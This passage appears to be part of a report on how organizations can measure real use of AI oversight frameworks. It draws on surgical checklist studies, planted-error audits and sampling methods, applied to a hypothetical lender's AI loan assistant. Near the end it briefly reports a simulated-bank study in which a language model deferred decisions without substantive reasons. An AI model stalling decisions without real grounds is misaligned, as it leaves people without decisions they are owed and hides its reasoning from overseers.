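Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The estimated odds of death were 9% lower after the checklist, with a plausible range from 20% lower to 3% higher. The checklist is therefore very unlikely to have halved deaths in Ontario, but the study doesn't rule out a smaller benefit. If the fall of 0.06 percentage points was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths among the 106,370 later operations, which would easily justify the few minutes of conversation the checklist takes.

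One explanation is that hospitals adopted the checklist without using it properly. Their rates of use, at least 98% of operations after June 2010, were self-reported, and the Canadian staff whom Gagliardi and colleagues interviewed described changes that removed much of the conversation. But 97 of the 101 hospitals had used an educational program or other special effort to introduce the checklist, and Ontario's approach followed the World Health Organization's advice.

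The other explanation is that the 2009 study overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so any other improvement at those hospitals would be credited to the checklist. *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014), a reply to critics, points out that the reported benefit was larger than the combined effect of the checklist's parts. Canadian hospitals had also been doing several of those parts for decades, such as monitoring patients' oxygen.

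Urbach and colleagues were right to complain that many critics assumed poor implementation and few considered that the checklist might not work. If supporters credit the checklist when deaths fall and blame poor implementation when they don't, no result can count against it. Supporters of an AI framework could easily reason the same way. Poor implementation is a good explanation only if somebody has measured it, and Ontario's self-reports of nearly 100% compliance did not help measure it.

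Comparing patients within a hospital doesn't solve the problem. At a Dutch hospital described in the Ontario study, staff completed the whole checklist for 39% of operations. Compared with before the hospital introduced the checklist, the odds of death were 77% lower for those patients and 57% higher for patients whose teams skipped it. The most likely reason is that teams skipped it in emergencies, when patients were already more likely to die. The lender's reviewers might similarly have chosen short, simple files once the backlog built up, which would make the files they reread look unusually free of mistakes.

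Singer, Berry and colleagues surveyed staff at South Carolina hospitals for *Factors Associated with Effective Implementation of a Surgical Safety Checklist*. Where staff reported that teams always stopped at the three required moments, they also felt safer about being treated there and more often said the checklist had averted complications. But the answers about use and benefit came from the same survey, so enthusiasm for the checklist could have raised both.

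Urbach and colleagues called for trials that introduce safety measures to groups of staff or hospitals in random order. Arvid Haugen's team ran one at two Norwegian hospitals and published the results in 2015. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the fall in deaths was not statistically significant. The trial is better evidence that a carefully introduced checklist can reduce complications, but it doesn't show that a government can get the same result by requiring hospitals to report that they use one.

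### What is known about AI frameworks

Evidence on AI frameworks is much weaker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that evidence on how well AI risk management works in the real world "remains limited". Because incident reporting and monitoring are patchy, researchers can't easily tell how much current practices reduce risk, or even how consistently organizations carry them out. The report mainly covers companies that develop general-purpose AI, but deployers' practices are probably no easier to evaluate. Only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed were controlled experiments.

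*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) used software to search reports of 480 cases from a public database of AI failures for signs of governance. It found evidence of continuous monitoring in only 9.4% of cases. In 57.5%, somebody withdrew or suspended the system, but usually after the harm and under outside pressure.

Mumtaz and colleagues' most striking result is that, by their measure, 87.5% of the 24 incidents that organizations detected through their own monitoring at least partly met the EU AI Act's monitoring requirement, compared with 5.3% of the 456 incidents that outsiders found. However, their software counted how an incident was discovered as one of the signs of monitoring, so much of the difference follows from the definition. They also warn that organizations with internal monitoring may be better governed in general, and that the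 database probably misses problems that companies found and fixed quietly.

A more basic limit is that a database of failures doesn't include the deployers that had none. Suppose 50 of 1,000 deployers have an incident. The database would cover only those 50, so it could look the same whether or not monitoring works.

| | If monitoring prevents incidents | If monitoring has no effect |
|---|---|---|
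| Deployers that monitor | 500 | 200 |
| Incidents among them | 10 (2%) | 10 (5%) |
| Deployers that don't monitor | 500 | 800 |
| Incidents among them | 40 (8%) | 40 (5%) |
| Share of all incidents where the deployer monitored | 20% | 20% |

*Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) relays a statistic with the same problem, that 68% of organizations that suffered a breach had no AI governance policy. Without the same figure for organizations that had no breach, this is weak evidence that having a policy helps. Surveys don't supply a reliable one, because their estimates of how many organizations have a policy vary widely.

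Researchers can't easily judge frameworks by whether the number of incidents rises or falls, either. *Governing at Machine Speed* also cites a count of 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, but more organizations were using AI and more people may have been reporting its failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that organizations define, classify and report incidents differently, which makes the incidents hard to compare. A bank might record an incorrect refusal letter as an AI incident or a customer complaint, or not record it at all.

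Aravind and Christmann found that only thorough implementers of an environmental standard performed better. This makes it plausible that thorough AI oversight reduces harm, but the finding has the same weakness as the research on youth programs.

### A study that could answer the question

A large deployer could test whether fuller implementation reduces harm by introducing a framework step at its sites in random order, in a stepped-wedge trial. For example, a bank might have 24 loan offices that all use the same assistant and have never done second readings. No office would do them in the first quarter. Six more offices, chosen at random, would start at the beginning of each of the next four quarters, so all 24 would be doing them by the fifth.

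Because the order is random, well-run offices are no more likely than others to start early. The offices still waiting also provide a comparison. For example, if the vendor improves the model in the third quarter, wrongful refusals should fall in all 24 offices, so the bank wouldn't mistake the improvement for an effect of the readings.

The bank would have to measure harm separately from the second readings, because an office that starts them will record more mistakes simply by looking for them. Each quarter, an outside team could re-decide a random sample of applications from every office, without knowing which offices had started second readings, and count how many qualified applicants the bank had refused. Since the team would check every office from the beginning, any extra care that underwriters took because of the study should be similar everywhere.

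Other staff would measure implementation, including how many readings each office did and whether the second underwriter decided without seeing the assistant's draft. With both measurements, the bank could distinguish results that would otherwise look the same.

| | Wrongful refusals fall | Wrongful refusals don't fall |
|---|---|---|
| Offices do the readings properly | The readings probably help | The bank should redesign or drop the readings |
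| Offices mostly don't | Something else about the rollout may have helped | The bank still doesn't know whether the readings work |

Ontario's critics believed the province was in the bottom right-hand cell, but nobody had the data to show it.

The main analysis should compare offices that had been told to start with offices that hadn't, regardless of how many readings they did. Comparing diligent offices with lax ones would bring back the problem of better-run organizations.

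Such a study is feasible but would take a lot of work. If the outside team examined 100 qualified applicants per office each quarter, it would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrongful refusals from 6% to 4%, provided the readings helped about equally in every office. Over 15 months the team would examine 12,000 files, which at half an hour each would take 6,000 hours, or the time of nearly three full-time underwriters. The readings, at 50 a month per office, would take about 4,500 hours over the same period. A single bank might reasonably decline to spend more on the study than on the readings, but the result would be useful to every lender with a similar assistant, so a regulator or a group of banks could share the cost.

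Some offices would wait up to a year for a check that might help their applicants. That seems acceptable when the bank does no second readings anyway, as long as it promptly corrects any wrongful refusal the outside team finds.

The trial would provide little evidence about rare disasters, such as a faulty update that makes the assistant refuse thousands of people in a weekend, because even 24 offices might go 15 months without one. To find out whether its switch-off procedure would limit the damage, the bank would do better to run a drill and time how long it takes to stop the assistant.

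## Which measurements tell real use from paperwork?

A bank running a trial like the one in 24 loan offices would need to know how many second readings each office actually did. The easiest source is the office's own log. Hospitals have kept similar records of surgical safety checklist use for years, and researchers have compared them with what staff do in the operating room.

### What surgical records leave out

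At Flinders Medical Centre in Australia, patients' notes indicated that staff had completed the surgical safety checklist in every operation, but observers saw staff do it correctly and in full in 3.5% of cases (*Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*, Brown, Bermingham and colleagues, 2021).

Comparisons elsewhere found smaller gaps. Salgado, Barber and Danic (2019), in *Objective Assessment of Checklist Fidelity Using Digital Audio Recording*, scored audio recordings from a US hospital. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, watched video of 45 gynecological operations in Denmark. *Use of surgical safety checklists in Australian operating theatres* reports on direct observation at 11 hospitals.

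| Where | What the records showed | What researchers saw or heard |
|---|---|---|
| Flinders Medical Centre | 100% of checklists complete | 3.5% correct and complete |
| US hospital | 97.6% compliance | 73.6% carried out exactly |
| Danish operating room | 89% of items done | 47% of items done |
| 11 Australian hospitals | 86% of items done | 27% of items done |

The Flinders figure is so low partly because a checklist with one missed item counts as incomplete. If a team did each of 19 items in 85% of operations, independently of the others, it would complete the full list in only about 5% of operations (0.85¹⁹). So the Flinders teams may have been doing much of the checklist. The American comparison has a different weakness, because the 97.6% came from an earlier report and practice may have changed in between.

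Staff skipped some checklist items more often than others. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) covers 854 operations at ten hospitals, where operating room staff discreetly took notes on their colleagues. Teams nearly always confirmed the patient and procedure, but they discussed expected blood loss in only 19% of cases. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) reports that teams at five British hospitals attempted the final, post-operation part of the checklist in only 9% of 294 operations.

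Observers can also judge a team unfairly. Biffl and colleagues point out that people who work together every week don't need to introduce themselves, and that anesthesiologists often see patients out of the observers' sight, just before they enter the operating room. An auditor who sat with the lender's underwriters might record that nobody discussed a doubtful file, when two of them had settled it over lunch.

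Flinders later raised its observed rate from 3.5% to 63%. It switched to a reusable laminated form, trained and coached staff, and adjusted the process in response to their complaints and suggestions. An audit of the notes couldn't have detected this improvement, because the rate recorded in the notes was already 100%.

A measure that is always close to 100% is of little use, even if accurate. OR Manager describes a study of 591 operations, 110 of which had a delay. Teams went through about 96% of the checklist items whether or not there was a delay, and they completed items purposefully slightly less often in the delayed operations (77.1% compared with 80.5%). That difference is small, but the share of items they went through showed no meaningful difference.

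### Doing every step and missing the error

Even an accurate record of the checklist wouldn't show whether anybody was paying attention. *The timeout procedure in pediatric surgery* (Muensterer, Kreutz and colleagues, 2020) tested attention by planting errors. Before each operation at a German children's surgery unit, the surgeon reads out the patient's details, and the rest of the team is supposed to object if something is wrong. In 120 of 1,800 operations over 16 months, one of two surgeons deliberately read out a wrong detail. The rest of the team didn't know about the study. If nobody objected, the surgeon corrected the detail before going on.

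The team carried out every element of the check in all 120 cases but challenged only 65 of the errors, or 54%. The researchers had expected more than 90%.

| Planted error | Challenged |
|---|---|
| Wrong sex | 23 of 30 (77%) |
| Wrong name | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| Wrong site or side | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| Wrong allergy | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Wrong operation | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Wrong age | 9 of 30 (30%) |

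The overall figure depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose. The unit would have scored 77% if they had planted only errors in the patient's sex, and 30% if they had planted only errors in age.

Some people may have noticed an error and kept quiet. Anesthesiologists made 64% of the challenges and medical students 1%, and the person making the mistake was the surgeon in charge. The researchers didn't ask anyone why they had said nothing. A hospital would need to know whether people missed the error or stayed silent, because training people to concentrate won't help a student who is afraid to speak. The study covered only one unit, so 54% is not a general rate for surgery.

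*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a similar test in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. All 27 would still have counted as humans in the loop. Few real products would be wrong as often as this one, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm relying on AI suggestions causes in a clinic.

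*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this kind of arrangement "fictional human oversight" when the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently. It recommends that organizations replace claims about human review with "explicit tests of reviewing power". Planting an error to see whether the reviewer catches it is probably the most direct such test.

### No validated scale for AI governance

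A researcher would normally look for a validated scale before inventing new measurements. Different raters score such a scale alike, and it has been shown to measure what it is supposed to. Nobody seems to have published one for fidelity to an AI governance framework, although *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* found 19 frameworks for health systems alone. *From Algorithm to Policy*, which surveys a decade of research on AI in healthcare, concludes that ethical principles lack operational measures and that AI researchers make too little use of implementation science.

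A few instruments measure something related to real use. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) sets out five levels against which a hospital rates itself. To reach the third, it needs a named governance body, documented testing on its own data, and live monitoring with a way to report incidents. These requirements are sensible, but a hospital could meet most of them by producing documents.

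*Measuring AI Leadership* (2026) has a subscale for implementation governance with good internal consistency among 201 working leaders. That means their answers to related questions agreed with one another, but the lender's directors might also give consistent answers that are wrong. For *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026), three engineering managers rated whether a set of risks matched their experience. That is a reasonable start, but three people are too few to validate a scale.

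The closest thing to a fidelity measure comes from a Romanian hospital where software warns nurses that a patient may be getting worse. Tănase, Mureșan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use*, audited ten uses of the software by each of 87 nurses, against five rules in the hospital's own procedure. A nurse had to:

- document that she had verified the output before acting on it
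- record the tool and its version
- note that she had told the patient about the AI, where the procedure required it
- report outputs that made no clinical sense
- keep patients' data out of AI tools the hospital hadn't approved.

Two auditors independently scored a fifth of the nurses and agreed closely, with agreement between 0.82 and 0.94 on each rule they both scored (1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce). Of the 870 uses, 76% met every rule that applied, but only 44 of the 87 nurses (51%) did so in all ten of their uses. A hospital could truthfully report either percentage, so anyone comparing two organizations has to check that both counted the same way.

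Four of the five rules concern what nurses wrote down. A nurse who glanced at the screen and typed "verified" would pass those four, much as the surgical teams at Flinders did. For the fifth rule, the auditors also used network logs, which the nurses didn't write. The auditors found four of the six nurses who broke this rule through the logs, and the other two through output from an unapproved tool left in their notes. The logs would miss a nurse who used such a tool on her own phone.

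### Nine markers for deployers

A marker is a measurable sign that staff are carrying out a framework step and that the step has consequences. Simons and Broniatowski warn that organizations can produce "framework-shaped artifacts" without changing what they can see, decide, escalate, correct or prevent. Markers should therefore cover those abilities as well as the documents. *Computable Gap Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Governance in Children's Centres* (2026) usefully requires a stated data source, sampling frequency and point of comparison for each metric.

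The table defines nine markers. A high score is good for all of them except copied text, though a high share of reviews with consequences needs careful interpretation.

| Marker | Numerator | Denominator | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory coverage | Systems in use that the inventory lists | All AI systems found in use | Purchasing records, network logs, interviews with staff |
| Assessment before launch | Systems with an assessment finished before their first real case | All systems that went live in the period | Document history and the system's usage log |
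| Reassessment after change | Material changes followed by a new assessment within 30 days | All material changes to the model, its task or its users | Release notes, settings logs, assessment files |
| Reviews with consequences | Reviews that changed, delayed or stopped a use | All reviews completed | Review decisions, compared with launch dates and settings |
| Planted errors caught | Planted errors that human reviewers flag | All planted errors sent to them | A confidential list of the errors, and the reviewers' decisions |
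| Time to fix | Findings fixed and retested by their deadline | All findings due in the period, including those still open | Issue tracker and retest results |
| Warnings answered | Warnings that reached someone able to stop the system and brought back a decision | All warnings raised | Emails, help-desk tickets, incident reports, minutes |
| Recorded adaptations | Departures with a reason recorded by the day they began | All departures from the written procedure | Change log, compared with task logs and observation |
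| Copied text | Assessments that mostly repeat another system's assessment | All assessments in the period | Text-comparison software, ignoring template wording |

The 30-day limit is a suggestion, and a bank should choose its own limit and define a "material" change before it starts counting. The lender might include a new model, a new task such as drafting refusal letters, and a new group of users. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) also proposes that incidents trigger a new evaluation. A gradual change in how much underwriters rely on the assistant is the hardest to include because it has no date. The lender could treat it as material when the share of drafts that underwriters overrule falls by half.

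### Who or what belongs in the denominator

Most errors in these markers come from leaving something out of the denominator. For example, a bank that takes its total number of AI systems from its inventory will always score 100% on inventory coverage. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes also counting how many AI identities, such as software agents' accounts, have a designated owner. This count is worth adding because a listed system without an owner is unlikely to be reviewed.

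An agency that reclassifies some AI uses as lower-impact can raise its compliance rate for pre-launch assessments without testing anything, because those uses no longer count in the denominator. FedScoop asked 28 US agencies whether they had met the April 2026 deadline for OMB's safeguards on high-impact AI. Some had, a few seemed to have missed it, and others had reclassified some of their uses. The new classifications may well be correct, but agencies should report how many uses they removed alongside the rate.

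People often report time to fix as an average number of days. Suppose the lender has ten findings in January, fixes six of them in five days each, and still hasn't fixed the other four in June. The average for the completed fixes is five days, which looks excellent. But by the definition in the table, with a 30-day deadline, the lender fixed 60% on time.

Warnings are the hardest to measure, because a complete list would include warnings that nobody gave. The Romanian auditors got around this by looking for alerts that had gone off while all of a patient's recorded vital signs were normal, and for outputs that the nurse's own note called inconsistent with the patient's condition. Of the 61 nurses who had at least one such case, 38 reported every one. The lender could similarly list the files in which an underwriter corrected a figure in the assistant's summary, then check how many of those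 corrections anybody passed on.

A warning also has to reach someone who can stop the AI. In an example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), the people who oversee each assessment of an applicant can disregard the AI's evaluation and judge for themselves, but only two other groups of overseers can stop the AI. An underwriter who tells the colleague at the next desk that the assistant's summaries have gone wrong has raised a warning, but not with anyone who can stop the assistant. A decision made in response to the warning counts even if it is to carry on, for example because the error affects only the layout.

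### Innocent reasons for a bad score

A bad score on any of these markers is a reason to investigate before drawing a conclusion. For each marker, the next table gives one innocent explanation for a bad score and shows whether people in other fields already use the marker or it is a proposal.

| Marker | An innocent explanation | Established or proposed? |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory coverage | The bank has just taken over another lender and its software | Established in IT security, for computers and software |
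| Assessment before launch | A vendor added AI to a product already in use | Proposed as a measure, though some agencies have a duty to test first |
| Reassessment after change | Several small updates arrived together, and one later assessment covered them all | Proposed as a measure, though ISO/IEC 42001 requires the reassessment |
| Reviews with consequences | Teams fixed the problems before the review | Proposed |
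| Planted errors caught | The errors were too subtle to affect a decision | Established in research on surgery and radiology |
| Time to fix | The fix depends on the vendor | Established in IT security |
| Warnings answered | Someone decided by phone and didn't write it down | Proposed |
| Recorded adaptations | Staff had to respond to an emergency and wrote it up afterward | FRAME is an established way to record changes, but this ratio is a proposal |
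| Copied text | Two branches use the same tool for the same task | Established for student essays, proposed here |

"Established" means only that people elsewhere count the same thing. Nobody has shown that any of the nine measurements predicts fewer wrong decisions at an organization that uses AI, so for now a good score is evidence only that staff carry out the framework.

The share of reviews that lead to a change has no correct value. A panel that changes every proposal may be strict, or it may be receiving bad proposals. A share of zero is more informative if there have been enough reviews. Suppose one proposal in ten has a fault that deserves a change. A panel that examined 24 proposals properly would find nothing to change only about 8% of the time (0.9²⁴). If the lender's panel has approved 24 in a row without changing any, either the proposals are unusually good or the panel isn't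 looking very hard, and somebody should read a few of the files to find out which.

### Why consequences are harder to fake

One person can write an impact assessment in an afternoon, file it correctly and pass any check that it exists. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) makes a related complaint, that organizations traditionally check compliance through documents before launch and rarely compare those documents with actual use.

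A delayed launch takes more people to fake. If the lender's review panel really postpones an assistant by six weeks, the delay will also appear in the vendor's invoices, the training calendar and the date of the first login. Different people keep those records for their own reasons, so a manager who invented the delay would need several of them to cooperate. A real delay also leaves the bank without the tool for six weeks, and few managers will accept that just to improve a statistic.

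A review panel could impose one-day delays or ask every team to reword a sentence, then report that all its reviews had an effect. To prevent this, the lender should count a change only if it affects who uses the system, what they use it for, what data it receives or how people check its output. A delay should count only if staff used the time to fix or test something.

Copied text is the weakest of the nine markers for similar reasons. Checking for it catches a manager who pastes last year's assessment into a new form, but a language model can now write 20 equally empty assessments in different words. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (2026) measured a similar problem across 300 cases in a simulated bank. When a language model had only written instructions to follow, 27% of its deferrals gave no substantive reason for putting off the decision. Adding mechanically enforced rules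 cut this to about 7%. The study tested a model's explanations rather than a risk team's, but a bank could similarly check whether each assessment contains at least one fact that is true only of the system it describes.

Software can also make some records harder to invent. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) describes a tool that tests a model and, when a control fails, automatically creates an action plan with milestones linked to that finding. The team tested it on a credit-scoring model and a medical imaging system. R. Cilla Ugarte, who worked on the paper, founded the company that maintains the tool. Automatic records would be a good source for measuring time to fix, since nobody has to remember to log the problem, but they wouldn't show whether underwriters open the payslips.

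### Planting errors in loan files

Planted-error tests are also hard to fake, because the reviewer doesn't know which files contain the errors. An underwriter who signs every file without checking it will catch none of them.

The lender also has to count false alarms, because an underwriter who flags every file will catch every planted error. If 20 of 200 files contain planted errors, she catches all 20 but wrongly challenges the other 180. The German surgical teams never wrongly corrected a detail in the 120 cases with planted errors, which makes their 54% easier to interpret.

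With permission from the bank's management, a small team could copy closed applications, remove the applicants' names, add errors to the assistant's summaries and put the copies in the underwriters' queue. One person would keep the list of errors and make sure no letter went out and no decision affected a real applicant. The bank could start with three kinds of error: a wrong income figure, a debt missing from the summary, and a refusal letter whose reason contradicts the file.

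The missing debt may be the most important error to include. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together the systems caught 93, and in all seven cases they missed, Litvak had deleted something from the paper. People may do better than those systems, but readers probably find a wrong number more easily than a missing one. A lender that planted only wrong numbers could therefore get a flattering score. For the same reason, it should report the result for each kind of error separately, as Muensterer and colleagues did.

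Testing can also change the behavior it measures. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which 93% of participants who had been told that the AI could be wrong later said they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of those who hadn't. Participants reported this themselves, so some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Still, underwriters who know that this week's files contain planted errors will probably read them more carefully than usual. To be fair to staff, the lender should tell them that it runs such tests, but not when it will run them.

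Showing the underwriters the results afterward has some value. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training people on cases known to be wrong and checking a sample of the decisions where they agreed with the AI. The planted files would already provide the training cases.

### Why one marker isn't enough

Even the best of these markers measures only part of what a bank needs to know. Suppose the lender restarts its 50 monthly second readings and its reviewers catch 54% of planted errors, the same share as the German teams. If the lender makes 40 serious mistakes a month, only about one will be in the files they reread. The reviewers will catch it a little over half the time, so they will find roughly one of the 80 or so mistakes made every two months. Better reviewers could at most double that. The number of files they reread matters far more here, and the planted-error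 score doesn't measure it.

Two hypothetical banks show what happens when someone tries to combine the scores.

| Marker | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory coverage | 38 of 40 (95%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Assessment before launch | 10 of 10 (100%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Reviews with consequences | 0 of 24 (0%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Planted errors caught | 4 of 20 (20%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |

Bank A keeps excellent records, but its reviewers notice very little. Bank B's reviewers notice much more, but 12 of its systems may never reach them. A simple average gives Bank A 54% and Bank B 58%, which makes two different problems look similar. It also treats the share of reviews with consequences as if 100% were the goal.

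*Who judges the judges?* partly solves this by giving each criterion a weight and a minimum score. With a minimum of, say, 50% for catching planted errors, Bank A couldn't make up for inattentive reviewers by completing more forms. Hussein and colleagues are stricter and let the weakest area cap a hospital's overall level, because one missing safeguard can undermine the others. That makes sense for safety, but it is harsh when a bad score has an innocent explanation. A bank would do better to publish the scores side by side and investigate the lowest.

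Collecting all nine measurements takes time. An auditor at the Romanian hospital spends about 45 minutes on each nurse, mostly examining records. A deployer without time for all nine could reasonably start with inventory coverage, planted errors and warnings answered. At the lender, a proper search for AI systems would have found the unlisted car-loan assistant. Errors planted in the refusal letters would have revealed that nobody was checking the letters, and any planted in the second-reading queue in November would have sat there unread. Tracking whether warnings were answered would have shown whether anyone had warned the head of credit risk about these problems, and whether he could act on them.

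## How auditors can check those measurements

A bank that scores itself on the nine markers has a reason to score itself well, so someone else has to check the figures. Financial auditors have long tested whether a company's controls, the checks it relies on to prevent or catch mistakes, work in practice. Most of their methods suit AI oversight fairly well.

### A control's design and its operation

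The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets rules for the auditors of US public companies. Under *AS 2201*, its standard on controls over financial reporting, auditors assess a control's design and operation separately. The design is effective if the control would prevent or catch serious errors when competent people with enough authority carry it out as prescribed. The operation is effective if such people are carrying it out as designed.

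The lender's three main checks give different combinations of answers.

| Check | Design | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Second readings | Reasonable for finding out whether underwriters just follow the assistant | Stopped by November |
| Monthly accuracy test | Out of date since August, when the assistant began writing letters | Carried out every month as written |
| Switch-off | No access rights and no written procedure | Nothing to test yet |

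It makes sense to look at a check's design first, because an auditor learns little from how often staff carry out a check that can't catch the problem.

### Building a list the lender didn't write

An auditor looking for a lender's AI systems should make her own list before she opens the lender's inventory. The PCAOB's *AS 2315* explains that an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To find out whether a company has left bills out of its accounts, she looks at later payments and checks that each one matches a recorded bill. For AI, she can start with payments to suppliers, staff expense claims, and logs of the outside services that the lender's computers connect to.

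Each of these sources has gaps. The lender's car-loan assistant came in a software update, so it isn't on any invoice. The access logs might not show it either, if the loan software connects only to the same vendor as before. The auditor would probably have to read the release notes or ask the car-loan team what had changed. If an underwriter used a chatbot on her own phone, it would not appear in any of these records.

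Two incomplete lists can still give an estimate of what both have missed. Suppose the payments reveal 24 AI systems, the access logs reveal 30, and 18 are on both lists. The logs therefore picked up 18 of the 24 systems found through payments, or 75%. If they also picked up 75% of all the bank's systems, the total is:

30 ÷ 0.75 = 40

The auditor has found 36 different systems (24 + 30 − 18), so about four are still missing. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The method assumes that a system missing from one list is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second. Free tools on personal phones tend to be missing from both, so the true total is probably above 40.

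### Following one application

Next, the auditor picks a refused application herself, since a manager would be tempted to offer one that was handled well. She follows it from its arrival to the refusal letter, using the same screens and documents as the staff. Financial auditors call this a walkthrough. At each step she asks the person doing the work what the procedure requires and what happens in unusual cases, such as an applicant with two employers.

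At the lender, the auditor would find that nobody reads the refusal letter before it goes out. If she asked the head of credit risk to show her how he would switch off the assistant, he would have to call the IT department. She can identify a missing step from one case, but she would need more cases to learn how often staff carry out a step that exists.

### Sampling the records

Suppose the lender's underwriters complete a review record for every application, confirming that they compared the assistant's summary with the payslips, bank statements and credit file. At 2,000 applications a month, there should be 20,000 records from February to November. The auditor selects 60 applications at random and finds a completed record for each one.

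She can't conclude that none of the 20,000 are missing, but she can put a limit on how many are. If 5% were missing, she would find 60 complete records in a row only 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). The usual upper limit is the missing rate at which that chance would be exactly 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

So she can be 95% confident that fewer than 4.9% of the records are missing, which could still mean nearly 1,000 applications. In a PCAOB example with the same numbers, an auditor who can tolerate a 5% failure rate may accept a sample of 60 with no failures, but two or more failures may be too many.

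Auditors often use smaller samples. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed six large accounting firms and found that their usual settings for testing controls implied samples of 22 to 59 items. The firms generally planned for no failures, and 22 items without a failure give 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%. When they found a failure, some would double the sample, but another firm said it usually didn't because it expected to find more failures.

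The choice of what to sample from can matter more than the size of the sample. The lender's log of second readings contains 312 entries. An auditor who drew 60 entries from the log could find all of them in order. If she drew 60 from the 500 planned readings instead, about 23 would be missing. If she drew only from readings planned for the months before June, she would find none missing, because the team did all its readings until then.

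Auditors should normally count a missing record as a failure, even though someone may have done the work without recording it.

### Repeating the work and watching it

The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by the strength of the evidence they ordinarily give. From weakest to strongest, they are asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and repeating the work. Asking staff is never enough by itself.

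That ranking suits tasks such as checking that two sets of accounts agree. It seems less suitable when the people under review write the documents and the task depends on their attention. In operating rooms, observers have repeatedly found failures that the paperwork did not show.

At University Hospital Graz in Austria, for instance, managers had collected surgical checklists without warning and counted the ticks. Staff had used the form in 93.1% of operations and completed it in 57.2%. Pairs of observers then watched 136 operations for *Reality check of using the surgical safety checklist* (Sendlhofer, Lumenta and colleagues, 2018). They saw staff tick items that nobody had answered, and on two occasions the person reading out the questions also answered them. They also saw teams carry out checks without ticking them. Counting ticks can therefore make a team look better or worse than it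 is.

People may also behave better when somebody is watching. Sendlhofer and colleagues argue that this had little effect at Graz because the observers still saw frequent errors, but the teams might have made even more errors without them. Department heads also had a week's notice of each visit. An auditor at the lender would do better to arrive on a random day and sit with whichever underwriters are working, although her presence could still change how they behave.

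An experienced underwriter on the audit team could avoid this problem by deciding the 60 sampled applications again from the original documents, without seeing the assistant's draft. This would test the lender's decisions, but if only 2% of them contain a serious mistake, she should expect to find about one, with a 30% chance of finding none. She would need to review about 2,000 applications to find 40 real mistakes, which is much more work than planting 40 errors.

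### Planting errors safely

An audit that plants errors needs a few more safeguards than the lender's own planted-error tests. A senior manager outside underwriting should approve it in writing, and the auditor, not the lender, should keep the list of errors. The lender must hold back any letters and make sure the planted applications can't trigger a payment or a search of a real person's credit history. Someone in IT should be able to withdraw the applications at any time, and the auditor should confirm at the end that all of them are gone.

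The test also takes underwriters' time away from real applicants. If the auditor plants 40 applications with errors and 40 without (to count false alarms), and each takes ten minutes to review, the underwriters spend about 13 hours on the test. A lender with a backlog should spread it over several weeks.

The lender and the auditor should agree on a pass mark before anyone sees the results. A control can be effective without being perfect, so the lender might reasonably require 80% rather than 100%. They should also agree that managers won't use the results to punish individual underwriters, who could otherwise challenge everything to protect themselves.

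### The paperwork passes and the check fails

In this hypothetical audit, half the planted errors are wrong income figures and half are debts missing from the assistant's summary. The auditor plants none in refusal letters because the walkthrough has already shown that nobody checks them.

| Test | Result | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Review records missing | 0 of 60 | 0% to 4.9% |
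| All planted errors caught | 22 of 40 (55%) | 40% to 69% |
| Wrong income figures caught | 16 of 20 (80%) | 58% to 92% |
| Missing debts caught | 6 of 20 (30%) | 15% to 52% |

The paperwork passes easily, but the underwriters' review fails. If the underwriters caught 80% of such errors, they would catch 22 or fewer out of 40 in only about one of every 3,000 tests. They wrongly challenged just two of the 40 applications without errors, so they weren't challenging files at random.

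All 18 applications with a missed error have a completed review record. According to the document system's log, in 11 of these cases the underwriter never opened the document that contradicted the summary, although she recorded that she had compared the two. In the other seven, she opened the document but missed the error. The first 11 cases suggest that underwriters are rushed or trust the assistant too much, which the lender would have to address. In the other seven, software that lists every debt in the credit file next to the summary might help.

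The ranges in the table assume that the results are independent. If the same two underwriters missed most of the errors, the result depends heavily on who was working that week, and the true range is wider, so the auditor should spread the errors across the whole team. The mix of errors also affects the result, since a test with only wrong income figures would have reached the pass mark.

### What a certification audit examines

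If the lender applied for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, its auditors would have to meet another standard, ISO/IEC 42006. ISO/IEC (2025) published it in July 2025 to add AI-specific rules to an older standard for all certifiers of management systems. A draft European version, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026), was open for public comment until October.

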